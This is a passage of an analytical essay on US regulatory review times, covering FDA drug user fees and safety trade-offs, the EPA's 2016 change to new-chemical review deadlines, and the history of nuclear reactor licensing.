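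Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reported clear errors in the 2012 data and the omission of obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added other variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also led the FDA's challenge to the 2008 study, so the reanalysis was not disinterested, but safety withdrawals are so rare that moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result. There is strong evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides, but only weak evidence that they make its decisions worse, and the wide intervals in the table are consistent with anything from a modest effect to a very large one.

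### Life-years gained and lost

Even if deadlines cause some harm, faster approval may help more people than it hurts. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that PDUFA had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years by bringing drugs to patients sooner. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because it attributed all of the withdrawals to PDUFA and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Philipson had earlier served as senior economic adviser to the FDA's commissioner.

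The loss is an estimate of actual deaths and illness, but the gain was converted from a dollar value. The economists used drug sales to estimate that earlier access was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers, a total they put at $14 billion to $31 billion. The published range equals that total divided by $100,000 per life-year, so it includes the companies' profits. Counting only the benefit to consumers at the same rate gives 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the estimated loss but by a much smaller margin at the low end. The low end of the published range is also sensitive to the economists' assumptions. It was 180,000 life-years in an earlier version, Philipson's *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*.

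The estimate of harm has a more serious weakness. It relies on voluntary reports to the FDA from doctors, patients and companies, and most adverse reactions go unreported. For example, the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month priority review, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues used reports to the FDA and attributed 1,349 deaths to the drug. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead compared patients on Vioxx with patients on other painkillers in the records of a large Californian health insurer. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. If 44 per cent of these were fatal, as they assumed, even the lower figure means over 38,000 deaths. At the roughly 16 years of life per death that Philipson and colleagues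 used, these deaths from Vioxx alone amount to more than 600,000 lost life-years, twice the highest estimate of the life-years gained from PDUFA.

Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as coming from a model built on assumptions. Even if they are right, PDUFA is to blame only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market or limited its use. That is possible, because results from a large trial showed signs of the heart risk in 2000, when a review as long as those common before 1992 might still have been under way. But nobody can know what the FDA would have done with that evidence, and slower reviews would also have delayed every useful drug of the period.

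The balance of benefit and harm therefore depends heavily on whether one attributes the harm from a single drug to faster review. Many small gains from earlier access can outweigh the harm from ordinary mistakes, but one mistake with a drug that millions of people take can cancel years of those gains. An average over a few years of approvals is weak evidence about the chance of such a mistake.

### Does paying the regulator buy its favour?

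Critics warned in the 1990s that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies, as Harvard Magazine recounts. They feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. By 2002 companies were paying half the cost of reviewing their own products, and today they pay well over half.

Defenders of the system reply that no company can buy an approval. The application fee is the same whether the FDA approves or refuses the drug, a refusal counts as much as an approval towards the agency's goals, and a company that dislikes a decision has to keep paying if it wants to sell drugs in the United States. They can also point out that the source of the FDA's money seemed to matter little for review times, but that doesn't rule out capture, because a captured regulator could lower its standards without changing its pace.

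The industry's influence is clearer in the limits on how the FDA could spend the fees. Under the first two versions of PDUFA, the agency could use them to review drugs but not for additional monitoring of drugs already on sale. It hired about a thousand reviewers in the first decade, and patients received new medicines sooner, but monitoring those medicines after approval still depended on funding from Congress. The companies' trade associations did not agree until 2002 that fees could support such monitoring. The plan was to spend about $71 million on it over five years and add 100 staff. By comparison, fees for drug review came to about $170 million in 2002 alone.

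User fees give the industry a say in the FDA's priorities, even if it has none in individual decisions, because the agency has to reach a new agreement with the same companies every five years and may have to lay off reviewers if the talks fail. This need not involve bad faith. Companies agreed to pay for faster reviews because they wanted them, and Congress could have paid for more safety monitoring from taxes at any time. A fixed fee that legislators set without the companies' consent would weaken the industry's influence, but companies would have no reason to support it.

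### The FDA since 2025

In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the FDA's full-time staff but spare inspectors and the people who review drugs, devices and food. Reviewers depend on colleagues who arrange meetings, manage files and write guidance for companies. If those colleagues leave, reviewers have to do the work themselves or go without it, so review capacity can fall even if the number of reviewers stays the same. Large cuts can also endanger the fees, because the FDA may collect them only if it spends a legal minimum of its own appropriation on drug review.

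Three months later the agency announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aims to cut reviews to one to two months for a few selected drugs that serve what the agency considers national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis or bringing manufacturing back to the United States. The company must submit its manufacturing data and proposed label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so some of the review takes place before the one-to-two-month period begins. A team of specialists then examines the application and meets to discuss it, whereas normally each discipline reviews its part separately.

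A review this short can still be careful. Much of a normal review period may be waiting time, and a team that puts its other work aside could spend as many hours on a file in six weeks as it would otherwise spread over ten months. But unless the team had time to spare, other applicants wait longer. The short deadline also leaves little time to ask the company for new data or call a meeting of outside experts, steps that Carpenter and colleagues suspected were suffering even under much longer deadlines. And because the FDA's leadership chooses which products qualify, a company has more to gain from political favour than under PDUFA, whose deadlines apply to whole classes of drugs.

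The FDA has also used AI to increase its capacity. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, a tool built on a large language model, to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help review trial plans. Some employees told reporters that summer that Elsa invented studies or misdescribed real ones, so they had to check its work. If checking a summary takes as long as reading the original, Elsa adds no review capacity, and if reviewers stop checking, they get through more work but with less care. Elsa is therefore useful for tasks where reviewers can spot errors quickly, and comparing two labels fits that description better than judging whether a trial was sound.

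The current version of PDUFA expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA opened the renewal process with a public meeting in July 2025, before its talks with the industry, and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. Companies again have to decide how much to pay and what they want in return, this time from an agency that has lost staff and has promised some applicants a decision in a fraction of the time PDUFA allows.

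## How the EPA's review deadline for new chemicals changed in 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to review a new chemical. Until 2016, a company could start production if the EPA took no action in that time, much as a drug company could start selling under the 1938 law. Congress then kept the deadline but required companies to wait for a decision, however long it takes. When Congress sped up drug reviews in 1992, by contrast, it did not change what happened when a review ran late.

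### The 1976 procedure

A company that planned to make or import a new chemical had to send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), it could then go ahead unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted against it. The agency could extend the period by up to 90 more days for good cause. It could also hold a chemical back until the company supplied more data, but only if it found that the chemical might be dangerous or that production and exposure would be substantial. Such a finding was hard to make for a chemical nobody had studied, and the law did not require companies to run tests before filing.

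The EPA made a formal finding on only about 20 per cent of submissions, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It "dropped" the other 80 per cent from further review and let those chemicals go to market. Some of them probably looked harmless to an experienced chemist, and others may have got through because nobody had time to look further. The figures don't separate the two groups, because the old default let both go to market.

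### The procedure since 2016

The Lautenberg Act, which amended the 1976 law in June 2016, requires the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before a company may start producing it. The company's notice must identify the chemical and the sites where the company will make it, describe the manufacturing process, and give information on environmental releases and workers' exposure. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that companies must supply what they know or can reasonably find out, but still do not have to run any particular test before filing.

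The 90 days begin once staff confirm that the notice is complete. Chemists check whether the substance is already on the EPA's inventory. Other specialists work out how it will spread and break down in the environment, and how it might harm people and aquatic life. Engineers estimate how much will escape and how much workers will be exposed to. If there are no test results, the reviewers use models and data on similar chemicals. They then combine the hazard and exposure estimates into a risk assessment, and a case manager discusses possible restrictions with the company.

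The review can end in any of five findings. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start production. The agency must issue an order if it finds that the chemical presents such a risk, that it may present one, that production and exposure will be substantial, or that there is too little information to judge. Missing data is now enough by itself to justify restrictions. An order can cap production, restrict releases into water, require protective equipment or require tests, sometimes before production starts.

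The EPA can still extend the review period by up to 90 days, but it must publish its reasons, and opponents can challenge them in court. By 2023 it had extended the period only once since the amendments, because of a government shutdown. Instead it relies on companies agreeing to suspend the review period. They did so in almost every review that ran past its deadline, so the agency does not count those deadlines as missed. A company cannot produce the chemical during a suspension, but it would gain little by refusing one, because under the amended law a missed deadline entitles it to a refund of its fee but not to start production.

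### Notices, decisions and staff

Companies filed an average of 617 premanufacture notices a year from fiscal 2010 through 2015, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The table shows figures for later years. Its middle column comes from GAO and covers reviews completed in each calendar year. The other columns use fiscal years, and the last one also includes notices for microbes and for new uses of existing chemicals.

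| Year | Premanufacture notices filed | Reviews completed within 90 days | Findings that imposed no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 416 | 7% | 22% |
| 2018 | 371 | 3% | 22% |
| 2019 | 178 | 14% | 77% |
| 2020 | 174 | 8% | 66% |
| 2021 | 196 | 6% | 58% |
| 2022 | 192 | 0% (to May) | 29% |
| 2023 | 169 | – | 19% |
| 2024 | 167 | – | 22% |

In every year from 2017, more than half of the completed reviews took over 180 days. A backlog formed at once because the new duty also applied to chemicals already under review, as the environmental group EDF (2017) pointed out. EDF called the backlog temporary, and the number of cases fell from 300 in January 2017 to below 150 by June. But on 1 April 2025 the EPA had 427 notices under review, about two years' work at its 2024 pace. If every review took 90 days, only about 50 would be open at a time. Companies were holding up 136 of the 427 because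 they had not yet sent information or signed an order.

Including exemption requests, 564 cases were open that day. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports a backlog of 571 on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January.

Before the amendments, the EPA made findings on only a fifth of its 617 submissions a year, or about 120. Companies filed about 210 notices of all kinds a year from 2019 to 2024, so the number of findings the EPA needed to make less than doubled. It made 117 in fiscal 2022 and 106 in 2023, close to the old number. The EPA says the amendments increased its workload about fivefold, based on the one-fifth share, which would be true if companies had kept filing at the old rate. The agency probably never had enough reviewers to assess every new chemical in depth, but under the old default the shortage did not produce a queue.

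Staffing barely grew after the EPA took on the new duty. The office that runs the programme had the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in 2018 and 305 in fiscal 2022, when it estimated that it needed 374. Every full review needs the work of a human health assessor, and in June 2022 the new chemicals division had two. Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process* reports that the agency's inspector general also found too few staff for timely reviews. Congress had allowed the EPA to recover up to 25 per cent of the law's costs through user fees, but the fees the agency set in 2018 brought in only about 13 per cent of its estimated costs, and the agency itself called that estimate artificially low.

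In 2025 every division of the office lost its director, its deputy director or both, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C's 2026 Forecast For U.S. Federal And International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (2026). Scientists from the EPA's research office joined the office, but the pace of reviews did not improve. In fiscal 2025 the agency received 154 premanufacture notices and completed 135 reviews.

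### Why a before-and-after comparison is weak

The 2016 amendments also gave the EPA strict deadlines for evaluating chemicals already on the market, and the office that reviewed new chemicals did that work too. A reorganisation in October 2020 permanently moved about 15 per cent of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to existing ones. Reviewers also had to consider uses that a company did not intend but the agency could reasonably foresee, which made each finding harder. Some of the delay would therefore have arisen even if Congress had kept the old default.

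The fall in filings also has more than one possible cause. Long waits may have discouraged companies, but so may the EPA's new fees. The steepest drop, from 371 notices to 178, came in fiscal 2019, which began in the month the fees were finalised. Some companies may also have limited their production to qualify for an exemption, which has a 30-day review period and is open to companies that plan to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. Exemption requests fell by about 43 per cent from their level before 2016, compared with about 70 per cent for full notices.

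The EPA's reading of the law changed as well. Under the same statute, the share of chemicals it cleared without restrictions rose from 22 per cent in fiscal 2018 to 77 per cent in 2019, then fell back to 19 per cent by 2023. It completed 402 cases in 2019, up from 262 the year before. The agency doesn't have to negotiate an order when it clears a chemical without restrictions, so a more lenient reading can raise output without new staff. These figures can't show whether reviewers were less careful in 2019 or had imposed needless restrictions in 2018.

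### Who bears the cost of a missed deadline

These changes don't alter the basic difference between the two defaults. In fiscal 2023 companies filed 200 notices and the EPA made 106 findings, a shortfall of 94. Under the 1976 rule, chemicals would have gone on sale without a finding, and workers, neighbours and customers would have borne the risk. Because the 2016 rule applied, companies instead waited or gave up. They withdrew 39 notices that year, and since 2016 about one in five completed cases has ended in withdrawal.

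Of the 1,801 findings that the EPA made between June 2016 and April 2025, 57 per cent restricted the chemical or blocked it, at least until the company ran tests. If the old rule had still applied and reviews had taken as long as they did, many of these chemicals could have reached the market without such limits. The share is a rough and inflated measure of the protection the public would have lost, because the EPA would have concentrated on the most worrying chemicals, as it presumably did before 2016. The EPA may also have restricted or blocked some chemicals for lack of data rather than a known danger.

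Chemical companies told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so delays also harm the public by keeping people exposed to older products. The head of the EPA's chemicals office conceded in June 2022 that the reviews had held back new chemicals, including some meant to replace riskier ones. The inventory lists more than 86,000 chemicals, most of them never evaluated for serious risks, and companies can keep selling them while possible substitutes await review. For its 2025 report, GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, too few to represent the industry. Sixteen reported delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones.

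This objection is sound for any new chemical that is safer, but neither the companies nor the EPA has measured how many are. Without a review, the main evidence that a substitute is safer comes from the company that wants to sell it. Letting every chemical through after 90 days by default would admit both good and bad substitutes. Speeding up reviews of chemicals that replace a known hazard would address the objection more directly, but it would take reviewers away from other applications.

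There is better evidence that the 2016 system reduced the supply of new chemicals. Companies must tell the EPA when they start making or importing a chemical it has reviewed. They sent 289 such notices in fiscal 2017, 85 in 2023 and 124 in 2024. The early figures include chemicals that the EPA reviewed under the old law, and the new fees may have contributed to the decline. Even so, the decline suggests that the new system has done more than delay each product by a few months.

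Health and environmental groups blame much of the delay on incomplete applications. In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*, Bennett of the advocacy group PEER says that reviewers sometimes receive little more than a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. An environmental health group told GAO that companies could shorten the wait by sending complete information up front, and that speed was the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure thorough review. The new default should encourage better applications because a company that submits incomplete data now prolongs its own wait. Under the old default, the agency had to find a reason to object before time ran out.

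That incentive has not been enough. Of the 258 risk assessments the EPA completed in the first half of fiscal 2025, 80 were revisions of earlier ones, which staff make when new information or questions arise. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified to the Senate for an industry coalition in March 2026, denied that missing data caused the delays. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports that he blamed vague wording in the 2016 law, which he said had led the EPA to find that the vast majority of new chemicals may present an unreasonable risk. The jump in completed cases in 2019 gives his explanation some support, while the number of revised assessments supports the environmental groups' view. Vague wording and missing data both take up the time of the same few reviewers.

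### Proposals to change the law again

Committees in both houses of Congress drafted amendments in early 2026. Michal Freedhoff, who helped write the 2016 law and later ran the EPA's chemicals office, told a Senate hearing that the Senate draft would let some new chemicals skip review by treating them as equivalent to ones already on the inventory. She noted, in testimony covered by Chemical Processing's *TSCA Reform Draft Sparks Senate Debate Over Chemical Safety, Innovation*, that most chemicals on the inventory have never been reviewed under the law either. She also said the office had about 40 fewer staff than at the end of the Biden administration, and that the draft's new duties would probably slow it down further.

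Opponents of the EPA's approvals have gone to court. One case challenges the procedural rules the agency adopted in December 2024, which may reduce delays. In August 2026, two non-governmental groups sued over the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*. Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached. According to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), Congress extended the agency's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026.

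## Reactor licensing in the United States from the 1970s to 2023

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States needs a federal licence. For most of the industry's history, no law set a deadline for the decision, so applicants waited when reviewers fell behind. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) handled licensing until January 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Congress had split the AEC partly because critics objected that the same agency was promoting nuclear power and judging its safety.

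### Two licences for each reactor

According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98 per cent of the American reactors now in operation went through a two-step licensing process. The utility first needed a construction permit, for which it filed a preliminary safety report, an environmental report and antitrust information. The agency's staff sent back several hundred questions in two rounds, then wrote their own safety evaluation, which went to an independent committee of 15 nuclear experts. Other reviewers considered the environmental effects, the need for the electricity and the utility's finances.

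Finally, a three-member licensing board held a public hearing. An article from the Cato Institute pointed out that the law required this hearing even if nobody opposed the reactor. Neighbours, state governments and campaign groups could take part as "intervenors", and the losing side could appeal within the agency and then to the courts.

*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that only 30 to 35 per cent of a reactor's design was complete when the agency reviewed it for a permit. Engineers designed the rest during construction, while the agency reviewed their work. As the plant neared completion, the utility applied for an operating licence, and opponents could ask for a second hearing. This let engineers use what they learned from other plants, but a utility could spend over a billion dollars before it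 knew whether it would be allowed to run the reactor.

### The order boom and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, according to the NRC's history of nuclear regulation. The AEC could not hire qualified reviewers fast enough. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average time to get a permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

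The applications were also harder to judge. Manufacturers were selling reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when the largest in operation produced about 200. In the larger reactors, a melting core might break through the containment building, so safety depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water. In tests on a nine-inch model core in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had drained the model. The result showed that the AEC could not reliably predict how the real systems would behave, though it didn't prove that they would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

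The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster and tried to settle the matter quietly. It withheld the results from the congressional committee that oversaw it and issued interim rules within months. Scientists at its own laboratories shared some of the outside critics' doubts about those rules, and the AEC eventually held 135 days of hearings on them.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC feared longer reviews and its staff were already overwhelmed, so it planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at a hearing only if someone raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* that the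 AEC had to make its own assessment for every plant.

The ruling applied to reactors already operating or under construction as well as to new applications, so it immediately created a large backlog, much as the 2016 chemicals law did at the EPA. In 1972 Congress feared power shortages and let the AEC issue temporary operating licences without an environmental review for about a year.

The table combines figures from Ehrlich and from Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, both of whom used Department of Energy records. The two averages differ because of the delay between application and permit. Most applications from 1970, for example, did not lead to a permit until 1972 or later.

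| Year | Applications filed | Mean months to permit, by year of application | Permits issued | Mean months to permit, by year of permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 16 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 1967 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| 1968 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 14 |
| 1969 | 11 | 28 | 7 | 18 |
| 1970 | 17 | 38 | 14 | 20 |
| 1971 | 12 | 35 | 4 | 21 |
| 1972 | 6 | 24 | 14 | 35 |
| 1973 | 24 | 27 | 14 | 34 |
| 1974 | 40 | – | 9 | 31 |
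| 1975 | 9 | – | 9 | 26 |
| 1976 | 4 | – | 9 | 25 |
| 1977 | 1 | – | 11 | 39 |

From 1966 to 1974 utilities filed 163 applications and received 104 permits. The agency therefore did have a queue, and it was growing.

### Why permits took so long

Cohen concluded that permits were slow mainly because the agency's own staff were unsure about safety, whereas the industry blamed intervenors for dragging out the hearings. She studied a sample of 116 reactors, using a statistical model that accounted for the year of application and the issues raised. Permits took about 11 months longer (standard error 3.5 months) when a hearing dealt with possible accidents. Disputes under the new environmental law added about six months. Procedural objections came up in 94 per cent of the contested cases with well-funded opponents but added no measurable delay.

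Her evidence on workload is less clear. Even after she allowed for the issues, applications from 1970 and 1971 took 14 to 16 months longer than those from 1966, while those from 1972, when utilities filed only six, took about five months longer. An overloaded staff could explain this pattern, but the new environmental reviews also fell most heavily on applications from 1970 and 1971, and the model can't separate the two effects. Opponents may also have raised accident risks mostly at sites that would have worried the reviewers anyway.

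Ehrlich looked at 24 projects that had received permits by the end of 1977 and found that they took, on average, ten months longer than the agency's 21-month target. Safety and environmental questions accounted for about six months of delay, as did public participation, though the two overlapped. More reviewers could have shortened the queue, but finding out whether emergency cooling worked required experiments. The AEC had repeatedly delayed its main test reactor and moved money from it to other projects.

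### The pause after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held and very little radiation escaped, but the NRC stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. It allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence that August, about 17 months after the accident. It licensed more than 40 other reactors over the following nine years.

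The pause directly affected only plants that were ready to start, but the requirements that followed affected many more, because about 90 reactors had been under construction in late 1978. The NRC tightened operator training and the review of control rooms, and it required each utility to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles. This last rule gave state governments a way to obstruct plants they opposed. New York refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner agreed never to operate it, although the NRC had already licensed it for low-power tests.

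### Was licensing the binding constraint?

GAO's *The Department of Energy's Nuclear Powerplant Siting and Licensing Bill* (1978) put planning, licensing and building a reactor at 10 to 12 years, with four for licensing and more than six for construction. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* claimed that regulation took up the overwhelming majority of a 12- to 15-year process. That claim is hard to reconcile with GAO's figures unless most of the construction period counts as regulation.

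Ehrlich studied why reactor construction was late. For 84 unfinished reactors, he found that the utilities' latest projected completion dates were on average 26 months later than their original ones.

| Cause of delay during construction | Months per reactor | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Problems raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Government, including states and courts | 5.0 | 19% |
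| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labour and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Unknown | 2.3 | 9% |

The NRC was responsible for at most two of the 26 months. AEC commissioner William Doub had made a similar point about plants due to open in 1973. In remarks quoted in an NRC document, he said that even if regulatory delays tripled, they would not come close to those from construction and manufacturing. As a regulator, he had a reason to say so, but he was commenting on another agency's data.

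Ehrlich's method probably understates the effect of regulation. He counted a delay only if a utility missed its own target date, and utilities could allow for stricter rules when they set the target. Reactors that opened in the early 1970s had taken about five years to build, while those due in the next few years would take about seven and a half. A delay from one cause could also conceal a delay from another. Money problems held up the Catawba reactors in South Carolina, but the review of their emergency cooling would have delayed them anyway.

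The fall in orders is stronger evidence that licensing was not the binding constraint after 1974. Electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, but after the 1973 oil embargo it grew much more slowly than utilities had forecast. Cancellations outnumbered new orders in 1975 and 1976, and utilities placed no orders after 1978. Applications fell from 40 in 1974 to one in 1977. If review capacity had been the constraint, that drop should have let reviewers catch up and more reactors go ahead. Instead, utilities cancelled reactors that already had permits. According to an NRC brochure, about 100 plants entered licensing but never completed it.

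High interest rates made every delay more expensive, whatever its cause. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) reported rates of 15 to 20 per cent and delay costs of up to $500,000 a day. A utility that had borrowed $1.2 billion at 15 per cent would owe nearly that much in daily interest. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, no utility would seriously consider ordering a reactor by the early 1980s.

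Licensing may still have contributed to the fall in orders. A utility that expects to wait three years for a permit has to forecast demand three years further ahead, and it may prefer a coal plant that it can build sooner. Until about 1974, demand was strong and applications were piling up, so slow reviews probably limited how quickly utilities could start building.

### Slow reviews and costly requirements

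A regulator can raise the cost of a reactor by taking too long to decide or by requiring more equipment, stronger structures and more inspections. Hiring reviewers reduces only the cost of delay, because a utility that must install a second cooling system has to pay for it however quickly the permit is approved. Rules that change during construction are especially expensive, since workers may have to tear out finished work while interest accumulates.

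Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, tried to measure the effect of regulatory requirements in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He compared 46 reactors completed between 1972 and 1978 with coal plants from the same years. Excluding inflation and interest, the cost per kilowatt of capacity rose by 142 per cent for reactors and 68 per cent for coal plants. He attributed most of the rise for reactors to safety rules that multiplied as the industry grew. The comparison is useful because both industries faced the same general problems with labour and materials. But he used the size of the nuclear industry as a proxy for regulation, so anything else that got worse as the industry grew would look like an effect of the rules.

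Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2007) calculated the full cost of electricity from 99 American reactors, including interest. Power from the most expensive reactor cost more than three times as much as power from the cheapest. All had the same federal regulator, so some of the gap must reflect how well utilities built and ran their plants, though later plants also faced stricter rules and higher interest rates.

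Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that American costs began to climb steeply with reactors started in the late 1960s, well before Three Mile Island, while South Korea's costs fell over time. This suggests that nuclear power does not have to become more expensive as a country builds more of it. The study used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. Koomey, Hultman and a colleague objected that this omits much of the added cost of long construction, and that including early demonstration reactors distorts the trend.

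In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the costs of American plants by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants were also far less productive than the industry had assumed. But accounts show what a company paid for, not why, and some of the extra supervisors were there because the rules required more inspections and paperwork.

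The four studies disagree about how much of the increase was due to regulation, but none attributes it mainly to a slow permit queue. Stricter requirements and poor management both had larger effects, and each made the other worse because badly run projects cope poorly with new rules.

There is also some evidence that careful reviews improved safety. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a reactor whose operating-licence review took 10 per cent longer had about 4 per cent fewer reportable safety events per month. The result held under many statistical controls. However, reviews may have taken longer because the NRC was adding requirements, in which case the required equipment may have improved safety, rather than the extra review time. Many reportable events are also minor, so the result is weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown.

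### Standard designs in France and the United States

France avoided much of this trouble by building the same designs repeatedly. After the 1973 oil crisis, its state-owned utility built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts, then 20 of 1,300 and four of 1,450, all from one manufacturer. Regulators could study a design once and then concentrate on the site and any changes. Costs still rose, but much less than in the United States. France's national audit office calculated in 2012 that the last reactors had cost about twice as much per unit of capacity as the first, after inflation.

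Factors other than licensing also contributed to the French results. The government was committed to nuclear power, a single customer ordered dozens of reactors in advance, and opponents had fewer ways to intervene. France started building a new design at Flamanville in 2007, after a long gap in construction. The reactor took 17 years to reach the grid and cost about four times its original budget.

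American reformers wanted similar benefits without a state monopoly. Ehrlich estimated that reviewers could match an approved design to an approved site in 12 to 18 months. He expected that merely issuing the two licences together would save almost no time.

In 1989 the NRC adopted new rules, known as Part 52, that allow it to certify a manufacturer's design, approve a utility's site in advance, and issue a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* explains that under the old system, reviewers did not fully resolve safety issues until the end. A combined licence instead lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before it can load fuel. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors in the United States* (2023) describes the main benefit as a lower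 risk of new requirements after construction.

In return, the company has to settle much more of the design before it starts and may need the NRC's permission to change it later. The new rules therefore suit a mature design better than an experimental one.

According to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, the NRC has approved eight of the 20 applications under the 1989 framework. Companies withdrew most of the others, many of them after natural gas became cheap, so the low approval rate does not show how often the NRC refused applications. Only one approved project has produced working reactors.

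### Vogtle, NuScale and Oklo

Southern Nuclear applied for a combined licence for Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia in 2008 and received it in February 2012, the first the NRC had issued. The review took so long partly because the design was not ready. The NRC had certified an earlier version of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in 2006, but it did not certify the version for Vogtle until December 2011, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC board to hear petitions on Palisades restart*. Southern could begin some work at the site in 2009, before it had the full licence.

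The owners of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia expected to spend about $14 billion and open the reactors in 2016 and 2017. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, and the total cost exceeded $30 billion. Factories delivered faulty or late sections, American builders had lost their experience with reactors, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The licence also caused some of the delay. In 2012, steel reinforcement in the foundation did not match the approved design, and the operator, Southern Nuclear, needed a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete. But the review took four years and construction took about twelve more, so the plant would have been very late and expensive even if the licence had been granted immediately. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina also had a licence, and their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

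Around the start of 2017, NuScale, an Oregon company, asked the NRC to certify a small 50-megawatt reactor. The application ran to about 12,000 pages, and NuScale said preparing it had cost more than $500 million. The staff finished their safety review in August 2020, about three and a half years after accepting the application. The formal rule certifying the design took until January 2023, so procedure after the main technical work took about 40 per cent of the total time.

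By then NuScale had moved on to a more powerful version, which needed a new review. Its first customer, a group of utilities in western states, cancelled the project in November 2023 after the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The certification had taken six years, but the project failed because too few utilities wanted the electricity at the new price.

Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in March 2020 for a combined licence for Aurora, a reactor of only 1.5 megawatts that would use heat pipes instead of water to cool its core. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents or about which parts of the reactor mattered for safety, but Oklo was free to apply again.

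Supporters of new reactors saw the denial as a sign that the NRC could not handle unfamiliar designs, and its reviewers did have far more experience with large water-cooled plants. But a tiny reactor still needs an accident analysis, even if it shows that little could go wrong. The denial also ended a review that could have lasted for years, as drug reviews had when the FDA accepted unfinished applications. Hiring more reviewers would not have supplied the missing information, although with clearer guidance Oklo might have learned sooner what the NRC needed.

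### Paying reviewers by the hour

The NRC charges applicants for each hour its staff spend on a review, under its Part 170 fee rules. The rate was $300 an hour in fiscal 2023, so a question that takes reviewers 1,000 hours to resolve adds $300,000 to the bill. The applicant also pays its own engineers and consultants to answer the question.

Under hourly fees, applicants pay less for a complete application or a familiar design because each takes less work to review. Hourly fees also tie the regulator's income to the amount of work it does, unlike the FDA's flat fees.

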